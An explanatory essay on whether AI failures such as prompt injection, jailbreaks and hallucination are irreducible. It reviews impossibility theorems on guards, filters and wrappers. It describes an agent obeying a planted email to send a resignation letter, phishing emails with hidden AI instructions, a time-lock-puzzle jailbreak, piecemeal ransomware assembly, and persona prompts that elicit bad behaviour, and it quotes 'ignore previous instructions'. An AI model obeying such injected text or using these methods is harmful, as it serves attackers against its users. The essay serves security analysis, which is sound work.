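# Deciding when an AI failure mode should be treated as permanently irreducible

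## What does it mean to call an AI failure irreducible?

An AI failure mode is a kind of error with a common cause, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Developers repair many failure modes soon after finding them. But some developers, security agencies and researchers have concluded that a few have no complete repair and will keep occurring at some rate. They call these failures irreducible, inherent or unsolvable, often without stating which systems, uses and attackers they mean. A company that accepts this conclusion has to plan for the damage, when it might otherwise wait for a repair.

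OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The agent is a language model connected to software tools. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The tools turn its output into clicks, keystrokes and sent messages. In OpenAI's demonstration, an attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the planted email, treats its text as an order, and sends the resignation letter.

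This attack is a prompt injection, which places instructions in content that an AI system reads so that the system serves the attacker. OpenAI found the resignation exploit with its own attack-finding program and used the finding to strengthen the agent's defences. Criminals also use prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could lead an AI assistant to summarise the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

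If someone now says that this can never be fixed, they must be talking about a wider class of attacks or systems than the one resignation email, which OpenAI has already used to harden its agent. The claim could mean at least four things.

### Four claims that sound alike

People make similar statements about other AI failures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce one from a film review. The model correctly rated the review as negative, but rated it as positive when "this sorry movie" was changed to "that sorry movie". A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact, and it can occur without an attacker. Developers often add a guard, a program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and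 blocks some of them, but guards also fail.

The existence claim is that some input will always make the system fail, however rare that input is. For example, a filter might block any email containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) warns that an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways that such a filter would miss. So a successful wording exists, regardless of how often anyone will send it.

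The rate claim is that no system of a stated kind can stay useful while keeping its average failure rate in ordinary use below some positive floor. For example, someone might claim that a language model that must answer every question will always get some share of them wrong, because people ask about facts its training text never contained.

The attacker claim is that someone who keeps trying will eventually cause the failure. If each hostile email has a one in a thousand chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sends a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who sends five thousand has a more than 99% chance. A defender could therefore report a success rate of 0.1% per email and still be compromised. OpenAI makes roughly this claim when it says it expects adversaries to keep adapting and calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

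The design claim is that the failure will last as long as the current design is kept but might end with a different one. David C argues that current language models make no inherent distinction between instructions and data inside a prompt, and only predict the next token. On this account, the weakness comes from how the models process text.

None of the first three claims implies the design claim, as two cases from outside AI show. The first involves SQL, a language for querying databases. An old-fashioned web page pastes whatever a visitor types straight into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database execute it. All three claims hold for this page. Some input always breaks it, a persistent attacker will find that input, and ordinary visitors cause errors at some steady rate, because a name like O'Brien contains an apostrophe, which marks the end of a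 piece of text in SQL. But these failures are caused by the page's design, and all three claims stop holding once the developer switches to parameterised queries. These pass the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database never interprets it as an instruction.

Suppose an office assistant approves invoices from the text of emails alone, and a fraudster sends an invoice worded exactly as an honest new supplier would word it. Again, some input defeats the assistant, fraud gets through at some average rate, and a patient fraudster eventually succeeds. But a completely different program reading the same text would do no better, because the honest and fraudulent messages are identical. Calling the supplier would help. So even after establishing the existence, rate and attacker claims, one still has to find out why the failure persists before concluding whether a redesign would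 help.

All four claims also differ from the economic judgement that a fix costs more than it saves. A company could require a person to approve every message an agent sends, which would stop most unwanted resignation letters, and decide that the delay is not worth it. The company would still accept that a remedy exists, and it could change its decision when prices change. Finding new types of failure might also become much more expensive over time. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) postulate that the number of distinct failure types a developer discovers grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If real discovery runs close to that limit, then on their cautious calibration, finding five more types requires about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many. A developer might reasonably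 stop looking at that point, even though the undiscovered types could still be fixable.

### A general form

It helps to write these claims in one notation. Let S be a class of systems, u a minimum level of usefulness, D the uses to which people put the system, and A the attacker, including what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. Then

floor(S, u, D, A) = the greatest lower bound of P(s fails under D and A), over all systems s in S with usefulness of at least u.

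In words, the floor is the lowest failure probability that useful systems of the stated kind can reach or approach. The notation helps compare sources from different fields but is not an established definition. Few authors specify all four terms, and usefulness is especially hard to measure.

The floor on failure rates is their greatest lower bound, which can be zero even if every system fails sometimes. Imagine a series of systems that fail in 1% of cases, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on without end. Every system in the series fails sometimes, but for any rate above zero, some system in the series fails less often.

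Changing S can reverse a verdict. In the database case, the floor is positive for pages that paste text into commands and zero for pages that use parameterised queries. In the invoice case, the floor is positive if S contains only programs that read the email, but it may be close to zero if S also contains offices that telephone the supplier. Whether the phone call counts as a new design or as new information depends partly on how one defines S, which is a good reason to define it explicitly.

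Changing u matters most for hallucination. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that the easiest way to reduce the risk is to abstain, that is, to decline to answer when unsure. A model that always abstains never states a falsehood, so the floor is zero for any model when u is zero and no answers are required. A claim that hallucination is unavoidable must therefore assume that the model has to answer some questions, and the strength of the claim depends on how demanding that requirement is.

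D can be as wide as all possible tasks or as narrow as one office's routine. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite set of fixes can cover every distinguishable failure over an unbounded range of tasks, but that a bounded deployment may be tractable. They define a deployment by its inputs, data formats, users, knowledge source, acceptance criterion, policies, workflow length and time window, so answering medical questions from a curated library and answering them from arbitrary web pages are different deployments. They cite evidence that failures repeat within a narrow field. On HumanEval, a test of programming ability, two error types made up 86% of failures across 14 models. But they assume that a deployment's list of failures is finite or nearly so, and even a deployment with a short list can have a failure rate above zero. Scope also matters for proofs of undecidability. These proofs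 show that no program can answer a certain question correctly for every possible input, but a given deployment may never receive the inputs on which a program fails.

An attacker who sends one untested email is much weaker than one who can rehearse. OpenAI gave its automated attacker a simulator that runs the target agent on a proposed injection and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again before committing to a final version. Outside attackers do not see those reasoning traces. The same agent could therefore have a low residual rate, meaning how often a failure still occurs after the available fixes, against an attacker who cannot rehearse and a high one against an attacker who can.

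### Bayes error, a floor with an exact value

One kind of error floor has a precise definition in statistics. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, and the Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given population of inputs and labels, with no limit on training data or computing power. Suppose a classifier receives inputs that are identical in everything it can see, and that 98% of them carry label A and 2% carry label B. The Bayes error is then 2%, which the classifier achieves by always answering A. If it instead answers B at random in a share q of cases, its error rate rises to 2% plus 96% times q.

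For a population of varied inputs, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, use the standard formula for two labels:

Bayes error = the average over inputs x of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)),

where η(x) is the probability that an input x carries label A. If half the inputs split 98 to 2 and the other half always carry label A, the Bayes error is 1%. The formula does not refer to any particular classifier, as *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) points out, so a better classifier cannot change it. In the notation above, S contains every possible rule for labelling the given inputs, u requires an answer each time, and there is no attacker. That last condition is easy to forget. The 2% is an average over a fixed population, and an attacker who can choose the cases will send only those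 with label B. The classifier that always answers A then fails every time.

Knowing the Bayes error would tell a developer when to stop trying, but it is hard to estimate reliably. Ushio and colleagues describe an estimate for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that was higher than the error rate a real model had already achieved. The estimate relied on 47 to 63 human judgements per image, made after the photographs had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. People disagreed about the blurred pictures more than the original labels warranted, so the estimate largely reflected the people doing the labelling. Using well-calibrated probabilities does not guarantee a good estimate either. Suppose two labels are equally common and perfectly distinguishable, so the true Bayes error is zero. A program that reports a 50% chance for every input is perfectly calibrated, since half the inputs carry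 each label, but applying the formula to its reports gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%.

### Inherent chance or missing knowledge

Even a correctly calculated Bayes error is a floor only for classifiers that see those inputs. If we add a second measurement to the 98-to-2 case that always reads 0 for label A and 1 for label B, each combined input has a single label, min(η, 1 − η) is zero everywhere, and the floor falls to zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same effect with two groups of points that overlap along one axis but separate completely once a second axis is added. They note that a model with more measurements generally needs more data. Useful measurements reduce this kind of uncertainty on average, but not in every case. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, gives the example of a property that seems almost certain not to sell until one learns that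 it is a Park Avenue penthouse, at which point the chance of a sale may move towards one half.

Engineers have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty is inherent in the process, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural reliability, make the distinction depend on the modeller. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possible way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. Even the coin toss can change category because, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues remark, someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict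 the result better than chance.

If that is right, "irreducible" is always relative to a model and to the measurements someone is prepared to make. The label is not therefore arbitrary. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider it useful because, within a fixed model, engineers can use it to see where further effort could help. But it is easily misapplied, and Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, find that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations.

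One such mistake is to conclude that error has reached a floor because more data has stopped helping. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a small counterexample. There are two places to collect data, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At place 0 every label is a fair coin toss unrelated to the hidden bit. At place 1 the label equals the hidden bit. A learner trained only on data from place 0 will predict the label at place 1 correctly half the time, whether it has seen ten examples or ten billion. A single observation from place 1 removes the uncertainty. Young also gives a noisy version in which a small share of the training data comes from place 1, and there the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one example in a million is informative, a training set of a few thousand is practically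 useless. The construction is artificial and doesn't show that any particular AI failure behaves this way, but it does show that a lack of improvement with more data is weak evidence of permanence when all the data came from the same source.

A language model can sometimes get the missing information by asking the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention the request "Write a post announcing a new post-doc position", which leaves the length, tone and audience open. A model's answers to it will vary, and more training cannot reveal what this user wanted, but the user can say if the model asks.

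The resignation email is harder to classify. The mail software records which messages came from outside, so the information needed to tell an order from a stranger's text exists. The problem arises when the agent's software puts the user's request and the stranger's email into one prompt. Developers can mark the outside text as data, and David C accepts that this makes attacks harder, but he sees it as adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not inherently make. If he is right, the obstacle is the technology's design rather than chance or a missing measurement, and the case for permanence depends on his claim about that design.

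## What can an impossibility proof show about a failure?

Engineers can dispute David C's argument about how language models process text, but they can't get around a theorem whose assumptions hold. An impossibility proof can therefore strongly support calling a failure permanent, but only in systems that meet its assumptions. Its conclusion may also concern something other than how often a product goes wrong. Much of the theory concerns guards, and part of it goes back to a discovery made in the early 1950s about ordinary computer programs.

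### Questions that no program can answer

A yes-or-no question about texts is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every possible text and always finishes. For example, "Does this text contain the word *password*?" is decidable because a program can search the text from start to end. A question is undecidable if no such program can exist, no matter how fast the computer is.

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever finish, which is called the halting problem. Running the program is not enough to find out, because one that is still running after a year might finish tomorrow. Suppose a program H always predicted the answer correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, then loops forever if H predicts that it will finish and finishes if H predicts that it will loop. H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist.

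Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs do when they run, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program A, one could write a new program that runs A in a simulation where it cannot touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when A finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved a similar result about detecting computer viruses. These theorems rule out a single checker that is right about all programs, but a checker may still be right about most of them, or reject every program that it cannot verify.

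In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to language models. A company that wants to block malicious code written by a model has to judge what the code would do when run, and the theorem implies that no guard can always judge this correctly. They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length.

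### Which policies a guard can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out exactly when a perfect guard can exist. In its model, a generator is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and returns a text, and a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard reads both the prompt and the output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. The guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can be sound just by blocking everything, or permissive just by passing everything, so only exactness is hard to achieve.

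Their Theorem 1 concerns a full generator, one that can produce every finite text. For such a generator, a policy has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable. Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a sound guard blocks infinitely many outputs that it should have passed.

If an exact guard exists, it can be used to build a program that decides the policy. To check whether the policy forbids a text w, the program runs the generator on each combination of prompt and seed in turn until it produces w. The search always ends because the generator can produce every text. The program then gives the guard w and the prompt that produced it, and the guard classifies w correctly. Conversely, any program that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard. If the policy is undecidable, every guard must misclassify infinitely many texts. If a guard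 misclassified only finitely many, a programmer could list them and reverse the guard's output on each, and the corrected guard would decide an undecidable policy.

A guard that is itself a language model is still a program, so the theorem covers it. Amer and colleagues also prove that if the policy is undecidable, any guard that makes random choices will misjudge some output at least half the time.

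Whether a policy is decidable depends on its wording. A ban on texts containing any phrase from a finite list is decidable, because a program can check a text in a single reading. The guard can then enforce the list exactly, though rewordings still get through. A ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the actions a program performs while running, since a program could delete files and never finish. But a ban on programs that delete a file within their first million steps is decidable, because the guard can run each program for that many steps and watch. Amer and colleagues also prove that a policy forbidding every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, a result related to theorems about hallucination.

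Theorem 1 shows that every guard, however good, misjudges at least one output. A designer can avoid this limit by choosing a decidable policy, restricting the outputs, or not judging programs from their text.

Limiting the outputs can be as simple as setting a maximum length. A language model with such a limit is not a full generator, and it can produce only finitely many texts. A table with the correct verdict for each text would be an exact guard. The table would be impractically large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. And if the policy is undecidable, no single program can construct the correct guard for every length limit. But as Amer and colleagues point out, neither fact shows that a particular length-limited system lacks an exact guard, or even one that takes little compute.

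A guard can also avoid mistakes by judging actions as they happen. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as a program that inspects each action just before another program performs it and can stop that program. No guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but a monitor can stop the program when it tries to delete one. The monitor makes no mistakes as long as someone has listed the harmful actions and it can see and stop every one.

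In the resignation email example, a monitor could stop the agent from sending any email to the chief executive, because it can recognise that action. If the policy forbids only emails that the user would not have wanted, the monitor has to judge each message before it goes out. The problem of judging text then remains, and if the policy on messages is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly.

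### Infinitely many errors, but almost no failures

Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on average error. The theorem is about the number of texts, and even infinitely many texts can have a tiny total probability.

A simple generator might write random words, tossing a fair coin after each one to decide whether to stop. Any sequence of words can occur, so the generator is full. The chance that a text runs past 40 words is 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. If a guard has the correct verdict for every text of up to 40 words and blocks everything longer, it wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted texts under an undecidable policy. But a service producing a billion outputs a day would make such an error at most about once every three years. Extending the correct verdicts to 50 words would divide that rate by 1,024, and one could keep extending them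 indefinitely.

Every guard in this series makes mistakes, but their average error can be arbitrarily close to zero. More generally, Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy, any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some sound guard wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. So if S contains every possible guard and nobody is attacking, the rate claim is false in the theorem's own setting. The proof doesn't tell a developer how to build such a guard. Someone has to supply the correct verdicts for a finite list of texts, and if the policy is undecidable, no single program can do this for every such list.

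A low average error may not stop an attacker. If the guard passed all the longer texts instead of blocking them, its average error would still be at most one in 1.1 trillion, but anyone who could steer the generator towards a forbidden text of 41 words would get through every time. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss this causes. With an attacker behind one use in 10,000, a success rate of one half and a loss of $100,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, whatever the guard's average error. None of these three numbers follows from undecidability, and the same formula holds for decidable policies. Theorem 1 therefore gives little support to the attacker claim, which needs evidence about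 what attackers can do.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite set of fixes can cover an unbounded range of tasks, but their argument has a similar limit. They assume that the tasks keep producing failures that no finite set of fixes for the earlier ones would cover, and this premise already contains most of the conclusion. They acknowledge that the uncovered types of failure may have an arbitrarily small total probability, so this argument too shows only that such failures exist. A designer can also limit the system to a bounded range of tasks. Some fixes remove a whole class of failure. Constrained decoding, for example, gives zero probability to any token that would break a required format, which makes format violations impossible.

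### Filters that would take too long

An exact guard is of little use if it takes a century to run, so some researchers have turned to cryptography, which studies problems that can be solved in principle but would take too long to solve in practice.

Glukhov and colleagues use ciphers in a separate argument that applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to encode its answer with a rule the user can reverse, and the policy treats an encoded forbidden text as forbidden. Any text could be the encoded form of a forbidden one under some rule. If a guard cannot identify the user's rule, it must therefore either block everything or risk letting forbidden content through. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any encoding it is given, which Glukhov and colleagues thought more plausible for models with a code interpreter. A designer could avoid the problem by allowing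 only a pre-approved set of outputs, but the model would be much less useful.

They also describe an attack that would get past an exact guard. A user asks for several harmless functions in separate conversations and assembles them into ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Each output complies with the policy on its own, so the guard correctly passes them all.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no fast prompt filter can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a set amount of computation to open. The usual version starts with a number n, the product of two secret primes. Opening the puzzle means squaring a starting number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Cryptographers assume that nobody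 can speed this up without knowing the primes.

Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Suppose n = 77, which is 7 × 11, and the task is to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to work through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows them can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the answer from 2^4 = 16. With large primes and many squarings, the difference in effort becomes enormous.

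The attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, which produces digits that look random. Language models use random digits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker uses these digits to generate a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter with much less computing time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

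Ball and colleagues prove that some model defeats every fast filter, which is much weaker than proving that every model does. They admit that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", since it contains a decoder for hidden messages. They defend it by pointing to the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that people had once considered theoretical. The comparison is a fair warning, but one would still need evidence that a deployed model behaves this way. They also prove a related theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but they construct both the model and the definition of harm to make the proof work.

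The prompt theorem supports both the existence claim and the attacker claim for the model that Ball and colleagues construct, because an attacker can produce working prompts with little computation. It also supports a design claim about filters that are weaker than the model and cannot see inside it. A designer could remove the first condition by giving the filter as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that such a filter would itself need aligning, and that one might as well use it in place of the untrusted model. That is a reasonable objection about whether such a filter is worth building and can be trusted, but it does not show that the filter is impossible. They prove separately that extra time would not help against a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, though such a model is actively helping the attacker. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside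 a model cannot achieve safety, follows only if safety means a guarantee that holds for every possible model.

### The Defense Trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry instead of computability. It studies wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. Each prompt has a score for how badly the model would respond to it, and is safe if that score is below a threshold τ. A wrapper is continuous if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, utility-preserving if it leaves safe prompts unchanged, and complete if every rewritten prompt is safe. The paper proves that no wrapper can be all three if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and if scores vary continuously across it.

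The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Because it is continuous, it also leaves unchanged any prompt that safe prompts approach as a limit. The space is in one piece, so safe prompts must come arbitrarily close to some prompt z that is not itself safe, or else the safe region would be a separate piece. The score of z is at least τ because z is not safe, and at most τ because z is a limit of prompts that score below τ, so it is exactly τ. The wrapper leaves z unchanged and is therefore not complete.

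The theorem can hold even when the failure rate is zero. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and τ is 0.5. A wrapper leaves every number up to 0.5 alone and replaces each larger number x with 1 − x. This wrapper is continuous, changes no safe prompt, and makes every prompt safe except 0.5. If users pick numbers uniformly, the probability of picking exactly 0.5 is zero, so the failure rate is also zero. The theorem does show that a failure exists for continuous wrappers, but that failure is only a prompt that scores exactly τ, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge may be harmless.

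They also prove a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. It applies only if scores rise steeply enough past the boundary, relative to how far the wrapper can lower them. To test it, they scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompts, arranged by how indirectly each prompt asked for unsafe content and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 grid cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then built a smooth wrapper that met the steepness condition, and the three cells the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did. But they had designed this wrapper to move prompts almost at right angles (89.5 degrees) to the direction that would have lowered the score fastest. When they used an abrupt wrapper that could move a prompt up to eight grid steps, no unsafe cells remained.

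That last test shows what a designer gains by dropping continuity. A wrapper that replaces every prompt scoring τ or more with one fixed harmless prompt is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, if it can compute the scores correctly. Dropping utility preservation completely is easy, but the wrapper would be useless because it could replace every prompt with the same harmless one. Relaxing utility preservation slightly may be enough. If the wrapper is allowed to change the scores of safe prompts by up to ε, Bhatt and colleagues can prove only that some rewritten prompt scores at least τ − ε, which could be below the threshold.

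The assumption of connectedness is the hardest to defend. Real prompts are sequences of separate tokens, and there is nothing halfway between "this sorry movie" and "that sorry movie". If prompts are treated as separate points, every wrapper counts as continuous and the theorem no longer applies. The assumption suits images better, and researchers have proved other geometric limits for image classifiers. Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can draw a continuous surface through any finite set of observed scores, but a real wrapper only has to work on real prompts. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since a wrapper does this when it replaces an attack with a harmless prompt. They checked the theory with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the logic is secure,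 but Lean cannot check whether real prompts form a connected space.

Bhatt and colleagues list the defences that their theorems do not cover:

- safety training and changes to the model's architecture
- abrupt defences such as blocklists and classifiers
- filters on outputs, combinations of defences and human review
- systems that adjust their threshold or may reject a prompt.

They also found no unsafe prompts for GPT-5 Mini at a threshold of 0.5, so the theorems did not apply to it. At a threshold of 0.3, half of the 14 cells they filled for that model were unsafe. Whether the theorems apply to a model can therefore depend on the threshold.

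### Behaviour that training leaves in the model

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves an earlier theorem about the model itself. It treats a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Safety training can make α very small, but the paper assumes it does not reach zero.

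The prompt then acts as evidence about which component is writing. Each sentence typical of the bad component raises the odds in its favour, by a factor of roughly e^β or more, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart. Enough such sentences will outweigh any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt with this many sentences is sufficient:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4),

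where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score must come to the level set for the bad component.

Experiments on the LLaMA family of models suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of between two and seven sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the sum in brackets, which lengthens the prompt by less than one and a half sentences. The researchers also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, using text from a copy they had trained to behave badly. The model began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, as their estimates implied, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence.

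The theorem supports the existence claim. It also supports the attacker claim, because the proof includes a way to construct the prompts. It does not establish the rate in ordinary use, where people seldom write several sentences in the voice of a badly behaved model. The popular summary, that users can use prompts to elicit any behaviour a model retains with positive probability, leaves out some conditions. The bad component must behave badly whatever the prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the good one as the prompt grows. A small chance of producing one bad sentence does not establish either condition.

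A designer could try to remove the behaviour entirely, so that α is zero, or limit the length of prompts. Wolf and colleagues mention short prompts as a possible protection in theory, but a limit of one or two sentences would make most assistants unusable. They also restrict their analysis to models whose behaviour only prompts can change after training, and recommend methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate guard that blocks the hostile prompt. Later theory has sought limits that hold for every training method. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) characterises one, but only for a fixed starting model and a fixed measure of good output, so a different starting model could have a different limit.

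## Are hallucinations inevitable?

The theorems about guards prove that errors exist but don't show how often they occur, and much of the dispute over hallucination concerns the same gap. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes from a proof that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists that conclusion among common misconceptions. The two use different definitions of hallucination. Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts any departure from the one correct answer. OpenAI counts only confident false answers, which a model can avoid by saying "I don't know".

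### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues treat a model as any program that returns an output for every question, and the truth as a function f that gives each question exactly one correct answer. The model learns from examples of questions paired with f's answers. It hallucinates if, however many examples it has seen, it still answers some question differently from f.

To show that such an f exists, Xu and colleagues number the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all possible questions the same way. They choose f so that its answer to question 0 differs from model 0's, its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. To get infinitely many errors, they make f's answer to each question differ from the answers of all models numbered up to and including that question's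 number. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. The argument works for any family of models that a program can list, which they say includes all existing language models. They also prove the result for any single model.

The proof constructs f from the models' own answers, without using any fact about the world. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, illustrates the problem with a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester declares that the right answer is 3. Once the model has learned to answer 3, the tester changes the right answer to 4. No model can pass this test, so failing it is not evidence that a model is bad at arithmetic.

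In the proof, the function f that gives the correct answers is computable, so some program answers every question correctly. That program counts as a language model under the paper's definition. The theorem rules out a training procedure that could learn every possible truth, but a procedure might still learn the truths that people ask about.

Xu and colleagues bridge this gap by saying that their formal world is part of the real one. They also list real problems that are too hard for current models, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 strings, so no model could finish the list. But a model could say that it can't finish, and Bowen Xu objects that such a reply is not a hallucination. Xu and colleagues allow for such refusals, but argue that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, some f makes that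 answer wrong. This is true, but it again depends on choosing f to make the answer wrong. They also say that the theorem does not apply to models that get extra information from a database or a search engine, as many chatbots now do.

Later work still draws strong conclusions from this kind of proof. For example, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a diagonal argument to call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". That would be a claim about how often models hallucinate, and proving that they make infinitely many errors does not establish it.

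### Infinitely many errors, almost never met

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every computable model wrong on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that, even for this assignment, training can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. Both results can hold because the inputs that cause errors can together be very rare, which is also why a guard can misjudge infinitely many texts and almost never fail.

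Their proof uses a deliberately crude program that memorises every question and answer in its training data. If a user asks a memorised question, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. Very long questions are rare, so one can pick a length that few questions exceed. There are finitely many questions up to that length, so with enough training examples the program will have memorised nearly all the ones people are likely to ask.

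The theorem has three conditions on the data:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, one also needs a guarantee about how quickly long questions become rare.

The third condition is extreme. If questions use 26 letters and a space, and 1% of them are longer than 20 characters, the paper's formula requires about 8 × 10^33 examples to guarantee a hallucination rate of just over 2%. Suzuki and colleagues say that real models don't need that much data, because real language has patterns that their theorem doesn't account for. The theorem does refute the argument they set out to refute. If S contains every program and data is unlimited, the floor on hallucination is zero, so when a real model hallucinates too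 often, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm. But a floor could still exist for models trained on a realistic amount of text.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found such a floor for calibrated base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in natural text with that same probability on average.

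Calibration can cause a language model to make false statements. If a base model's training data doesn't include a certain person's birthday, its best prediction assigns each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. When the model generates a sentence that gives the birthday, it picks one of these dates at random and states it as a fact, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

How often this happens depends on how often facts come up that were not in the model's training text. Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate this from the training text. The estimate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the text contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person mentioned nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining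 nine do not contain the same fact. So about 20% of future birthday statements should concern someone new.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

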